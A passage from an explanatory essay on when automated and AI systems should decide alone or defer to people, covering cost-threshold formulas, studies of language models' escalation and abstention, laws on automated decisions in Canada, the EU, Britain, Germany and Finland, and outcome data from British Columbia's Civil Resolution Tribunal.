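Suppose the agent must either act or hold back, and let c be the probability that acting is right. C1 is the cost of acting wrongly and C2 the cost of wrongly holding back, each measured against what the right choice would have brought. The expected cost of acting is (1 − c) × C1, and the expected cost of holding back is c × C2. Acting is cheaper when

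(1 − c) × C1 < c × C2

Adding c × C1 to both sides gives C1 < c × (C1 + C2), so the agent should act alone only if

c > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The agent needs to be more than 50% sure that acting is right if wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, and more than 90% sure if wrongly acting is nine times worse.

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains it, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. Posner's injunction formula compares the two mistakes in the same way. Under that formula, the shop that faced losing its supplier needed only a 33% chance of winning at trial, and it had 40%. Machine-learning researchers use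 the ratio of the two harms to set a classifier's cut-off, as in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

The threshold depends heavily on how one scores the two harms. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) defends the rule and illustrates it with a scale that adds one unit of severity for every three years in prison. A wrongful 30-year sentence for murder is then ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the court must be at least 91% sure of guilt to convict. The same scale would let a court jail a shoplifter for four years when it was about 57% sure. Few people would accept that, and the fault lies in the scale rather than the algebra.

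The rule can also mislead when applied to one case at a time. In the earlier example of a $40 claim, a wrong payment costs the shop $40 and a wrong refusal costs it $300, so by the formula, the agent should pay any claim that is more than 12% likely to be valid. That would be sensible for a single claim but a bad policy, because customers would soon learn that the shop pays almost anyone who asks. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) raises a similar problem with a proposal to convict repeat offenders on weaker proof, at roughly 70% certainty. The police would then have more reason to pin unsolved crimes on people with records.

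Koppl's other objection applies to AI systems that use a person's history. If a juror thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty because of his record, a 70% standard can allow a conviction even when the evidence in court points towards innocence. A refund agent could likewise refuse an honest customer with good receipts because people like her have often cheated.

### When holding back means asking a person

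Asking a person costs k whether or not the agent would have been right. The agent should act alone if its expected loss, (1 − c) × C1, is less than k, so c must exceed 1 − k / C1. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this version and assumes that the person is always right. If asking costs $6, the agent must be more than 85% sure to act alone when a mistake would cost $40, and more than 99.85% sure when it would cost $4,000.

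If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the required confidence falls to 1 − k / (q × C1), where q is the share of errors caught. For a $500 loss, this is 98%, the accuracy of an agent with a 2% error rate. The stakes threshold therefore applies the confidence rule to an agent's average case.

The rule changes again when the helper decides the case afresh. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior AI agent can pass its task to a more reliable senior agent. After finishing its own work, the junior agent should escalate if its confidence is below the senior agent's reliability minus k / L. If the senior agent is right 95% of the time, the junior agent never needs to be more than 95% sure, however high the stakes, because the senior agent's answer would be no more reliable than that.

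*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a case in which the human helper is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If a question costs three units, a robot that diagnoses its own fault correctly 40% of the time should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 units if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% accuracy it should act, because its expected cost is 4.8 units if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. The break-even accuracy is 59%, and it rises to 82% if a question costs one unit. If a question costs ten units, the robot should never ask.

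All these rules need an accurate estimate of c, which many language models don't supply. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its own scoring rule rewards a model for answering only when its confidence is high enough, but doesn't give the model an accurate estimate of its chance of success.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand and recorded whether it acted or escalated. One model escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%. The trend in two other models' answers suggests they would escalate more than half the time even at 100%. The models also misjudged their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as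 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

The researchers then told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold for acting at a 75% chance of being correct. For a small Qwen model, this raised the share of correct choices between acting and escalating only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Training the model to write out the expected-loss calculation raised it to almost 100% when the model was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, and the share fell to about 84%.

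Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models answering factual questions responded even less to the required confidence level. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. These models are far behind the best current ones, but Moon also cites a case study of four frontier models that abstained more as the threshold rose. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, each still scored worse than if it had never answered.

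It is safer to apply the threshold in software outside the model, to a confidence score checked against known outcomes. A shop should calibrate that score on its own refund claims, because calibration on other cases may not carry over. When Moon calibrated such a score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the score did worse at a 75% threshold than the plain instruction that allowed abstention.

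### When waiting is worth something

Besides acting now or not acting, the system can often wait and decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Their example was land that someone might develop now or later. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value, or just option value.

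Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a shop's old order records. Deleting them would save $1,000 in storage this year and $1,000 next year. There is a 20% chance that a tax inspector will ask for the records next year, in which case not having them would cost $8,000. By the start of next year, the shop will know whether an inspection is coming.

- If the agent deletes now, the shop saves $2,000 and faces an expected loss of 20% of $8,000, or $1,600. The net gain is $400.
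- If the shop commits now to keeping the records for both years, it gains nothing.
- If the agent waits, the shop gives up this year's $1,000. Next year there is an 80% chance that no inspection is coming, and the agent can then safely delete the records and save $1,000. The expected gain is $800.

An agent that compared only deleting and keeping would delete, leaving the shop $400 worse off on average than if the agent had waited. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines option value as this difference between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments.

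The advantage of waiting disappears if the shop could restore deleted records for $500, because deleting now would then be worth $1,900. It also disappears if no new information is coming, because the shop would face the same gamble next year and would have paid for storage in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A rule that holds every irreversible action for 30 days is therefore worth little if nobody reviews anything during the delay.

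Waiting can be the worse choice. If storage this year cost $1,500 instead of $1,000, deleting now would be worth $900, more than waiting. Some opportunities also expire, so *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) weighs the value of the next piece of information against the losses from delay. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as the OECD notes about climate policy, because the world warms while governments gather evidence. A patient can be permanently harmed too if they run out of medicine while software waits for a test result.

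*Metis AI* (2026) argues that option value exposes a contradiction in AI systems that maximise expected utility, because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation and commit too early. This claim is too strong, because the record-keeping example uses only expected values, and waiting has the highest expected value once it is an option. An agent will commit too early if its designers let it choose only between "delete" and "keep", but they can fix this by adding the option to wait.

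Option value may also be small compared with ordinary mistakes about L. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits.

### Losses that resist pricing

Nobody can say what it costs, in dollars, to take a child from the wrong parent, but applying a threshold often doesn't require an exact figure. With the shop's figures, skipping a $6 review and leaving the decision to the system makes sense only if an error costs less than $500, and everyone agrees that a wrong custody decision costs more than that. The figure matters when the safeguard is expensive. If a hearing costs $3,000 and everything else stays the same, the threshold is $250,000, and people will disagree about whether a given harm exceeds it.

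A formula that multiplies losses by an error rate also ignores a person's claim to be heard, which Mashaw defended. The MIT notes raise a more serious worry, that following Kaplan's rule in a single case could mean convicting a person known to be innocent.

One reply is to prohibit some decisions outright, whatever the calculation shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does this with its list of irreversible actions. Lonkar proposes similar hard limits for document software. A system that too often mistakes outgoing payments for incoming ones would not be allowed to process documents automatically, even if it scored higher overall than its rival.

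Prohibiting AI from making certain decisions is easy to explain and hard to argue away one case at a time. But whoever lists the prohibited decisions still has to weigh trade-offs to choose them, and a long list sends reviewers cases that they can do little to improve. Outright bans are best kept for a few decisions where the harm is grave and almost everyone agrees that it is.

### Rare disasters

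Suppose most of the agent's errors cost $100, but one in 10,000 exposes the shop's whole customer database and costs $10 million. The average loss per error is about $1,100, which is above the $500 threshold. If only one error in 100,000 exposes the database, the average is about $200, and the agent may decide alone. Its authority therefore depends almost entirely on how often this error occurs. The shop has no way to measure that frequency, because at a 2% error rate it would take half a million decisions to produce 10,000 errors.

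A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Lonkar points out that after n independent trials with no critical errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 20,000 decisions without a critical error, the rate could be as high as one in about 6,700, which would mean an expected loss of $1,500 per decision. The true rate may be far lower, but it would take about three million decisions without a critical error to show, with the same confidence, that a review isn't worth $6.

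Capping the worst case is usually better than estimating its probability. An agent that can't read the customer database can't expose it, and one that can't pay out more than $500 on a claim can't lose $10 million on it. Many small losses can still add up, so the total needs a limit as well. Once the caps rule out the disaster, the shop can estimate the average loss from ordinary records and use the formula again. However, caps reduce the useful work an agent can do, and they fail if the designers overlook a way the disaster could happen.

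### Who bears the loss

Like Posner's formula, this one doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 decisions in which an error costs the customer $1,000. 900 of the customers are confident, and 90% of them would appeal if wronged. The other 100 are ill, busy or unsure of the language, and only 10% of them would appeal. With the earlier figures, the lasting loss from an error is $280 for the first group and $920 for the second. The average is $344, which is below $500, so the shop would review none of the decisions.

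With separate thresholds, the cutoff is $1,786 for customers who tend to appeal and $543 for those who don't, so the shop reviews only the 100 who don't, the group that needs the protection. Reviewing them costs $600 and prevents about $1,100 in expected losses, while reviewing all 1,000 customers would cost $6,000 and prevent only about $4,100.

Error rates can also differ between groups. Lonkar recommends reporting results separately for each language, document type and scan quality, so that high accuracy in a large, easy category doesn't hide failures in a small one.

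Separate thresholds require the shop to know who is vulnerable, which may mean asking about health or income, and people may reasonably refuse to answer. Review also takes time, so the customers it protects wait longest. Kubitschek's dialysis patient would want a person to look at her case before the suspension took effect, but the same delay would hurt her if she were waiting for a licence. Letting customers ask for a human decision without giving a reason could avoid both problems, though some of those who most need it won't know to ask.

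## Laws that limit automated decisions by their impact

When legislators write a rule, they rarely know the error rate or the catch rate that the cost formula requires. Laws on automated decisions therefore rely on criteria that people can assess in advance, such as how badly a decision could hurt a person, whether it calls for judgement, or what the system is for. None of the main laws treats proven accuracy as grounds for letting a system decide larger cases.

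### Canada's four levels

The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the rule that comes closest to a stakes threshold. It binds about 97 federal institutions and covers software, developed or bought since April 2020, that makes or assists decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even when an officer signs the decision and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, even when the software only gives the officer a score or a summary. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or to software that follows a clear legal rule without judgement, such as a minimum age of 18.

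Before launching a system, the department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk in six areas, worth up to 169 points. The right-hand column below gives invented scores for a system that screens grant applications.

| Risk area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
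| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The example's 90 points are 53% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III (51% to 75%). Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover precautions such as audit trails, privacy safeguards and a complaints process. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score. In the example, that lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45% of the maximum, and moves the system down to Level II.

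That changes who makes the decision. The next table is based on the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed amendments before the directive's June 2025 revision.

| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who decides each case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | None | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
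| II | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | At least one | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | At least one | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | At least two | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

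At every level, the department must tell people that software is making or assisting the decision and publish a plain account of how the software works. From Level II up, it must also give anyone it refuses a benefit or service the reasons specific to their case. Even at the lower levels, staff check the system's quality and can override it.

The department in the example can let its software decide alone because it took enough precautions. This is partly reasonable, since the cost formula also raises the threshold when appeals work well. But the department also earns points for consulting people during the design. Although consultation may improve the system, it doesn't compensate an applicant whom the software wrongly turns down.

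Adding up the points also gives the stakes too little weight, because almost two-thirds of the score measures things other than how much a wrong decision would hurt someone. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points in total. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would get 36%, which would place it at Level II and let it decide alone, although the written definition of Level IV would fit it better. No real system is likely to score like that, since one with grave effects usually handles sensitive data as well.

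Departments score themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside reviewers check the answers and confirm the level only for systems at Level II or above, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I avoids the check that would find the mistake. Publishing the assessment helps if somebody reads it. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that departments had wanted to know what standard they must meet and that nobody had developed one.

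### One line in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a single threshold for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces "legal effects" or "similarly significantly affects" them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome.

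The first half of the test covers any legal effect, regardless of size, so a €20 parking fine counts just as a deportation order does. The second half depends entirely on the size of the effect but gives no figure. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

Large fines can depend on this wording. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for blocking drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that it permanently removed some of those with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, gives the reasoning: no human took part, and a driver with a blocked account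 can't earn anything from the app.

Uber disputes this. It said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The small number of drivers may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it has no bearing on whether a driver who loses his income is significantly affected. The argument that suspensions were brief is better, because a driver blocked for an hour loses a fare or two, while one blocked for three weeks may miss the rent, much as Eldridge's family suffered while it waited for a ruling. Canada's levels take duration into account, but Article 22 has no degrees of significance. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and as of October no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection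 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Software can also determine the outcome of a case without making the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan because of her score asked SCHUFA for the data behind it and for corrections. As Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether producing a score that others use is itself an automated decision.

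In December 2023, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA could say that it only calculates scores, the bank could say that its staff decide, and the applicant would have no claim against either for the automated part. The bank often couldn't explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects, a point that lawyers had long disputed.

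The ruling's test is who determines the outcome, which is a better test than who formally issues the decision. It doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off. A loan officer who follows the score in 80% of cases is harder to classify, because she might have made the same decisions without it.

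The EU may soon loosen Article 22. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* describes a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission to allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even where a person could have made them. Companies could then use the contract exception for much of lending and insurance, since they would no longer have to show that a person couldn't make the decision. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. The Council settled its position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, and the European Parliament should settle its own in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two will negotiate after that, so the original Article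 22 still applies.

### Britain keeps the line and changes what happens above it

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, still cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. But an organisation may now generally let software make these decisions, provided it tells people, lets them contest the result and has a human review it if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government as calling the new rules a "more permissive framework".

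In effect, Britain has moved the human check from before the decision to after it, and made it available only on request. That is cheaper, but it removes little of the loss if few wronged people ask for a review, as in the earlier appeals example. The Act doesn't set a minimum rate of requests.

### Adding a person to escape the rule

Both Article 22 and its British successor cover only decisions made without real human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London public-sector technology body LOTI, notes that human review helps to determine whether the rule applies, as well as being a duty under it. An organisation that wants to avoid the rule can therefore add a person to the process, and it has a reason to choose the cheapest reviewer it can describe as a decision-maker.

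Britain's Home Office used software that sorted visa applications by risk. When campaigners sued, it replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (quoted in *When is a decision automated?*). Sorting can still influence a decision if officers look harder for reasons to refuse applications the software has marked as risky. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on its defence, and never fully disclosed how the tool worked.

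Others escape the rule without meaning to. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, found that employers often thought their recruitment software merely supported decisions when it was making them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Suppose a tool scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager the best 20. She chooses among those 20 people, but the tool has rejected the other 480 without anyone considering them.

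Regulators are defining what a human reviewer must do. Under draft British guidance, rubber-stamping a recommendation would not count as "meaningful" involvement, the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports, and ministers can make regulations on what that term means. Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to weigh all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, calls for more formal oversight where the risk is high and allows a lighter check where it is low.

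The Dutch requirement seems the most useful, because an outsider can test it. Reviewers who see only what the software saw can't meet it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises the legislation for saying too little about the quality of oversight. Canada avoids part of the problem by covering software that only assists an officer. Above Level II, however, it too relies on a human decision, and requiring a person to decide doesn't ensure that they catch mistakes.

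### Decisions that need no judgement

German and Finnish law restrict automated decisions according to whether they require judgement. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order a demolition or accept a repair. A margin of assessment is an area where courts defer to the authority's evaluation, as with an examiner's mark. German law allows machines to decide online vehicle registrations, for example.

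The exclusion covers fewer decisions than it seems to. For example, a German authority can ban a trader for being "unreliable". The law treats unreliability as a question with one right answer, even though it looks like a matter of judgement. A court can fully review the authority's answer, so on the usual reading the authority has no margin of assessment. Section 35a would then allow software to make this part of the decision if another law permitted it.

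Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are stricter about what software can be used. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law, so the authority cannot use a model that learns its own criteria from past cases. The person affected must generally also be able to request a free reconsideration, which the authority may not automate.

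These tests make automated decisions easier to audit. Where the law fixes the answer once the facts are known, an auditor can work out what the software should have decided, which is much harder with a discretionary decision. But the need for judgement is only loosely related to the stakes. A tax bill of €50,000 can follow mechanically from the figures, while waiving a €20 late fee may require discretion. A rule that leaves no discretion can also produce a badly wrong decision if the facts are false, for example because a register has recorded the wrong person's income.

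German tax law allows fully automatic assessments, but an official handles the case if the taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated field of the return. Taxpayers can therefore get a human decision without first receiving an unfavorable automated one, though they have to know what the field does.

An authority can also remove the judgement from a decision, as American welfare offices did after Goldberg. A law that allows automation only where a decision involves no discretion gives legislators a reason to do the same. If they replace "reasonable housing costs" with a fixed sum, software can decide the claim. The new rule treats people more consistently, but it makes no allowance for families whose costs are high for a good reason.

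### Consenting to an automatic conviction

Section 3 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 would allow automatic criminal convictions in England and Wales. It covers only offences that magistrates try, that carry no prison sentence, and that ministers have listed in regulations. The government said it would start with travelling on a train or tram without a ticket and fishing with an unlicensed rod.

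The prosecutor must offer the option, and an individual defendant must be an adult. The defendant pleads guilty online and agrees to the conviction and to a penalty fixed in advance, including any costs or compensation. No magistrate looks at the case. Anyone who pleads not guilty or declines the offer goes through the ordinary procedure, and a court can later set aside a conviction it considers unjust. Parliament left ministers to bring the power into force, and they do not appear to have done so.

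The software doesn't have to weigh any evidence, because the defendant consents to the conviction. The remaining errors are guilty pleas by people who had a defence, such as a passenger who couldn't buy a ticket because the machine was broken. Some people will accept a modest fine to end the matter without realising that they will have a conviction. The proposal sensibly limits the stakes by excluding prison, but pleading guilty should take more than a few clicks, and defendants should first have to answer on-screen questions about the common defences.

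Having a magistrate handle each case doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either. In August 2024, England's chief magistrate declared a group of fare-evasion convictions void because train companies had used a fast paper procedure that the law didn't allow for those offences. The error had continued for years even though a magistrate handled every case. The ruling affected an estimated 74,000 people.

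### A list of uses

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses eligibility for public benefits, scores people's creditworthiness or helps judges apply the law. The list also covers decisions to end a worker's contract, so a system like Uber's would probably fall under this law as well as Article 22.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. A bank could meet the oversight duty with staff who monitor an automatic lending system, but it would still have to satisfy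 Article 22 of the GDPR.

Lists are easier to apply than a word like "significant", but they leave gaps. The insurance entry covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so software that rejects a claim after a house fire isn't on the list. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider judges its own product, the same weakness as in Canada's self-scored questionnaire, and the exemption gives companies another reason to describe their software as mere support. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so many of the worst cases remain regulated.

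The oversight duties don't yet apply. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to a postponement on June 29. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Commission can add uses to the list, but the Act requires it to consider how severe the possible harm is and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. A company only needs to check whether its product is on the list, so any mistake in weighing the stakes stays in effect until the Commission or the legislature changes the entry.

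## What online tribunals report about outcomes and appeals

British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 to settle condominium disputes, and the province has widened its authority since then. It now also decides small debts, injury claims from car accidents, and cases about intimate images shared without consent. People make all its binding decisions, so its record isn't direct evidence of how accurate software is. But the province has raised the tribunal's limits several times, and the tribunal publishes detailed figures on how its cases end.

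### How a claim moves through the tribunal

A homeowner in British Columbia who wants a painter to return C$3,000 for a bad job starts with the Civil Resolution Tribunal's Solution Explorer. This free web tool asks simple questions, gives legal information based on her answers and offers template letters, but it doesn't decide the dispute. According to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and 25% of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users resolved their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but because the tool is anonymous, nobody can tell them apart from people who gave up.

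If someone files a claim against a painter, he has to respond by a deadline. If he doesn't, the claimant can ask for a default decision, in which a tribunal member generally assumes that he is liable. If he does respond, the two negotiate on a confidential online platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree during a stage called facilitation. If they reach an agreement, a tribunal member can turn it into an order that a court will enforce.

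If the parties can't agree, a tribunal member with legal expertise reads their evidence and arguments and issues a binding decision. Members usually decide on written material alone, though they can hold a hearing by video. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) lists fees of $125 to file and $100 more for a decision, with a waiver for people on low incomes. The loser can then ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the decision was reasonable or correct and whether the process was fair.

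People filed 8,806 claims in 2024/25, 13% more than the year before. The table shows how disputes ended that year and in July 2026. The July figures come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's monthly statistics.

| How the dispute ended | April 2024 to March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 3,740 (54%) | 426 (50%) |
| Final decision by a member | 1,598 (23%) | 184 (22%) |
| Default, or a party broke the rules | 1,097 (16%) | 225 (27%) |
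| Tribunal refused the claim, or other | 493 (7%) | 13 (2%) |
| Total | 6,928 | 848 |

The top row probably overstates how often people settle. In July 2026, claimants withdrew 378 claims, and the tribunal recorded only 48 as resolved by agreement. The tribunal says many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement. Others presumably withdraw because they are tired of waiting or expect to lose, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

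Default decisions are the closest the tribunal comes to deciding automatically, since it hears from only one side. In 2024/25 it ruled on 83 requests to cancel a default or non-compliance decision and granted 73 (88%), generally because the respondent had never received the claim. In the three years to March 2022, it granted 43%. The requests may have become stronger or the tribunal more lenient. Either way, dozens of people a year learn that they have lost a dispute they didn't know about, and others may never ask for a cancellation.

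### How its authority grew

The tribunal's powers expanded in steps. The last column shows the number of final decisions of all types, excluding defaults, that the tribunal had made by the end of the previous March.

| Start | New authority | Money limit | Earlier final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Condominium disputes | None | 0 |
| June 2017 | Small claims | $5,000 | 13 |
| April 2019 | Vehicle injury claims | $50,000 | 1,643 |
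| January 2024 | Damages over intimate images | $5,000 | 6,903 |
| March 2026 | Higher limit for those damages | $75,000 | 9,802 |

The table makes the vehicle extension look better supported than it was when the legislature passed it in spring 2018. That law let the tribunal decide injury claims worth up to ten times its limit for small claims. By the end of March 2018, the tribunal had made 235 final decisions, according to figures in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019 2020*. Only 100 of them were small claims, and none concerned an injury.

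Accuracy doesn't seem to have been the main argument for any of these steps. The original 2012 act already provided for small claims alongside condominium disputes. The vehicle changes were part of a government plan to cut legal costs at ICBC, the province's public car insurer, which was losing more than a billion dollars a year. For intimate images, speed mattered most, because a picture can spread while a court waits for documents. The tribunal closed those claims in 58 days on average in 2024/25, compared with 277 days for all disputes.

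These are fair reasons, and a low limit also caps what someone with a much larger loss can recover. But the limit rose to $75,000 for claims about intimate images, the area that outsiders can check least. The tribunal had made 121 final decisions on these claims by March 2025, and it keeps most of them private to protect the people involved.

The tribunal's reports justify its work mainly by citing access, cost and relief for the courts. The 2019/20 report says that without the tribunal, the Provincial Court would have had to resolve another 5,146 small claims that year. This assumes that everyone who used a cheap online service would otherwise have gone to court, and it includes 178 claims that the tribunal refused to accept.

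The reports also cite participant surveys. In 2024/25, 80% of respondents said the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 4% of those invited replied. Of the respondents, 71% had brought a claim and 20% had defended one. The tribunal surveyed people whose disputes had ended early or were being prepared for a final decision, so nobody answered after losing a contested ruling. Independent evidence was also scarce when the province was expanding the tribunal fastest. *Civil Revolution* (Sykes, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) noted this scarcity and reported its own survey of 49 users.

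An association of trial lawyers challenged the vehicle extension as unconstitutional. In 2021 the province's Supreme Court struck down the tribunal's power to decide whether an injury was "minor" and to rule on fault and damages up to $50,000. It held that these matters had belonged to the superior courts when Canada was founded, and that the province couldn't take them away. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in May 2022, reasoning that the superior courts still had a significant role in injury cases. In December the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report* for 2022/23 shows new vehicle injury claims rising from 210 to 1,385 in a year, mostly after that decision.

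The courts settled who could hold this authority, but not how well the tribunal used it. There is little evidence of how well it decides vehicle injury claims, because people settle or withdraw most of them. By March 2025 it had made 181 final decisions in these claims, compared with 6,911 in small claims. A good record on $2,000 fence disputes is weak evidence of how well the tribunal decides $50,000 injury claims, which may depend on conflicting medical opinions.

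### Where the objections went

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Changes to the Notice of Objection Process* explains that, until 2022, a participant who disliked a final decision in a small claim could file an objection within 28 days. This cancelled the decision and let both sides start again in the Provincial Court. In 2019/20, people did this in 132 disputes. The tribunal described the number as low, at 2.6% of the small claims it had completed. However, most of those claims had never reached a contested decision, and people who had lost by default could no longer object, so objections made up a larger share of final decisions, at 15%.

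The province abolished objections to small claims decisions issued from July 2022 onwards. Only judicial review remained, which is much narrower because the judge doesn't rehear the whole dispute.

| Small claims | 2021/22 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 892 | 1,081 |
| Objections | 110 | Abolished |
| Applications for judicial review | 2 | 18 |
| Challenges as a share of final decisions | 13% | 2% |

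The change in the law is enough to explain why appeal uptake fell by more than four-fifths. An operator of an AI system could produce the same apparent improvement by moving the "contest this decision" button to a less visible page. Uptake figures are therefore comparable over time only if the route, deadline and price of a challenge stay the same.

Parties to condominium disputes could once appeal to the Supreme Court on a question of law, if the court gave permission. An earlier change replaced those appeals with judicial review for disputes filed from January 2019.

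The objections could also have been used to test the tribunal's accuracy. People had filed 666 objections by March 2023, and in every case that continued, a judge would have considered the same dispute afresh. Comparing the two outcomes would have shown how often a court disagreed with the tribunal, at least among people unhappy enough to object. The annual reports give the number of objections but not what happened in those cases afterward.

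People also seem to seek judicial review more often when more money is involved. In 2024/25 they sought it 7 times in vehicle injury disputes, where the tribunal made 67 final decisions. That is about one application for every ten decisions, compared with one for every 60 in small claims. The numbers are small, and some applications may concern an earlier year's decision or a refusal to decide. Still, it makes sense that someone who loses $40,000 is more likely to pay for a court case than someone who loses $900.

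### What the courts sent back

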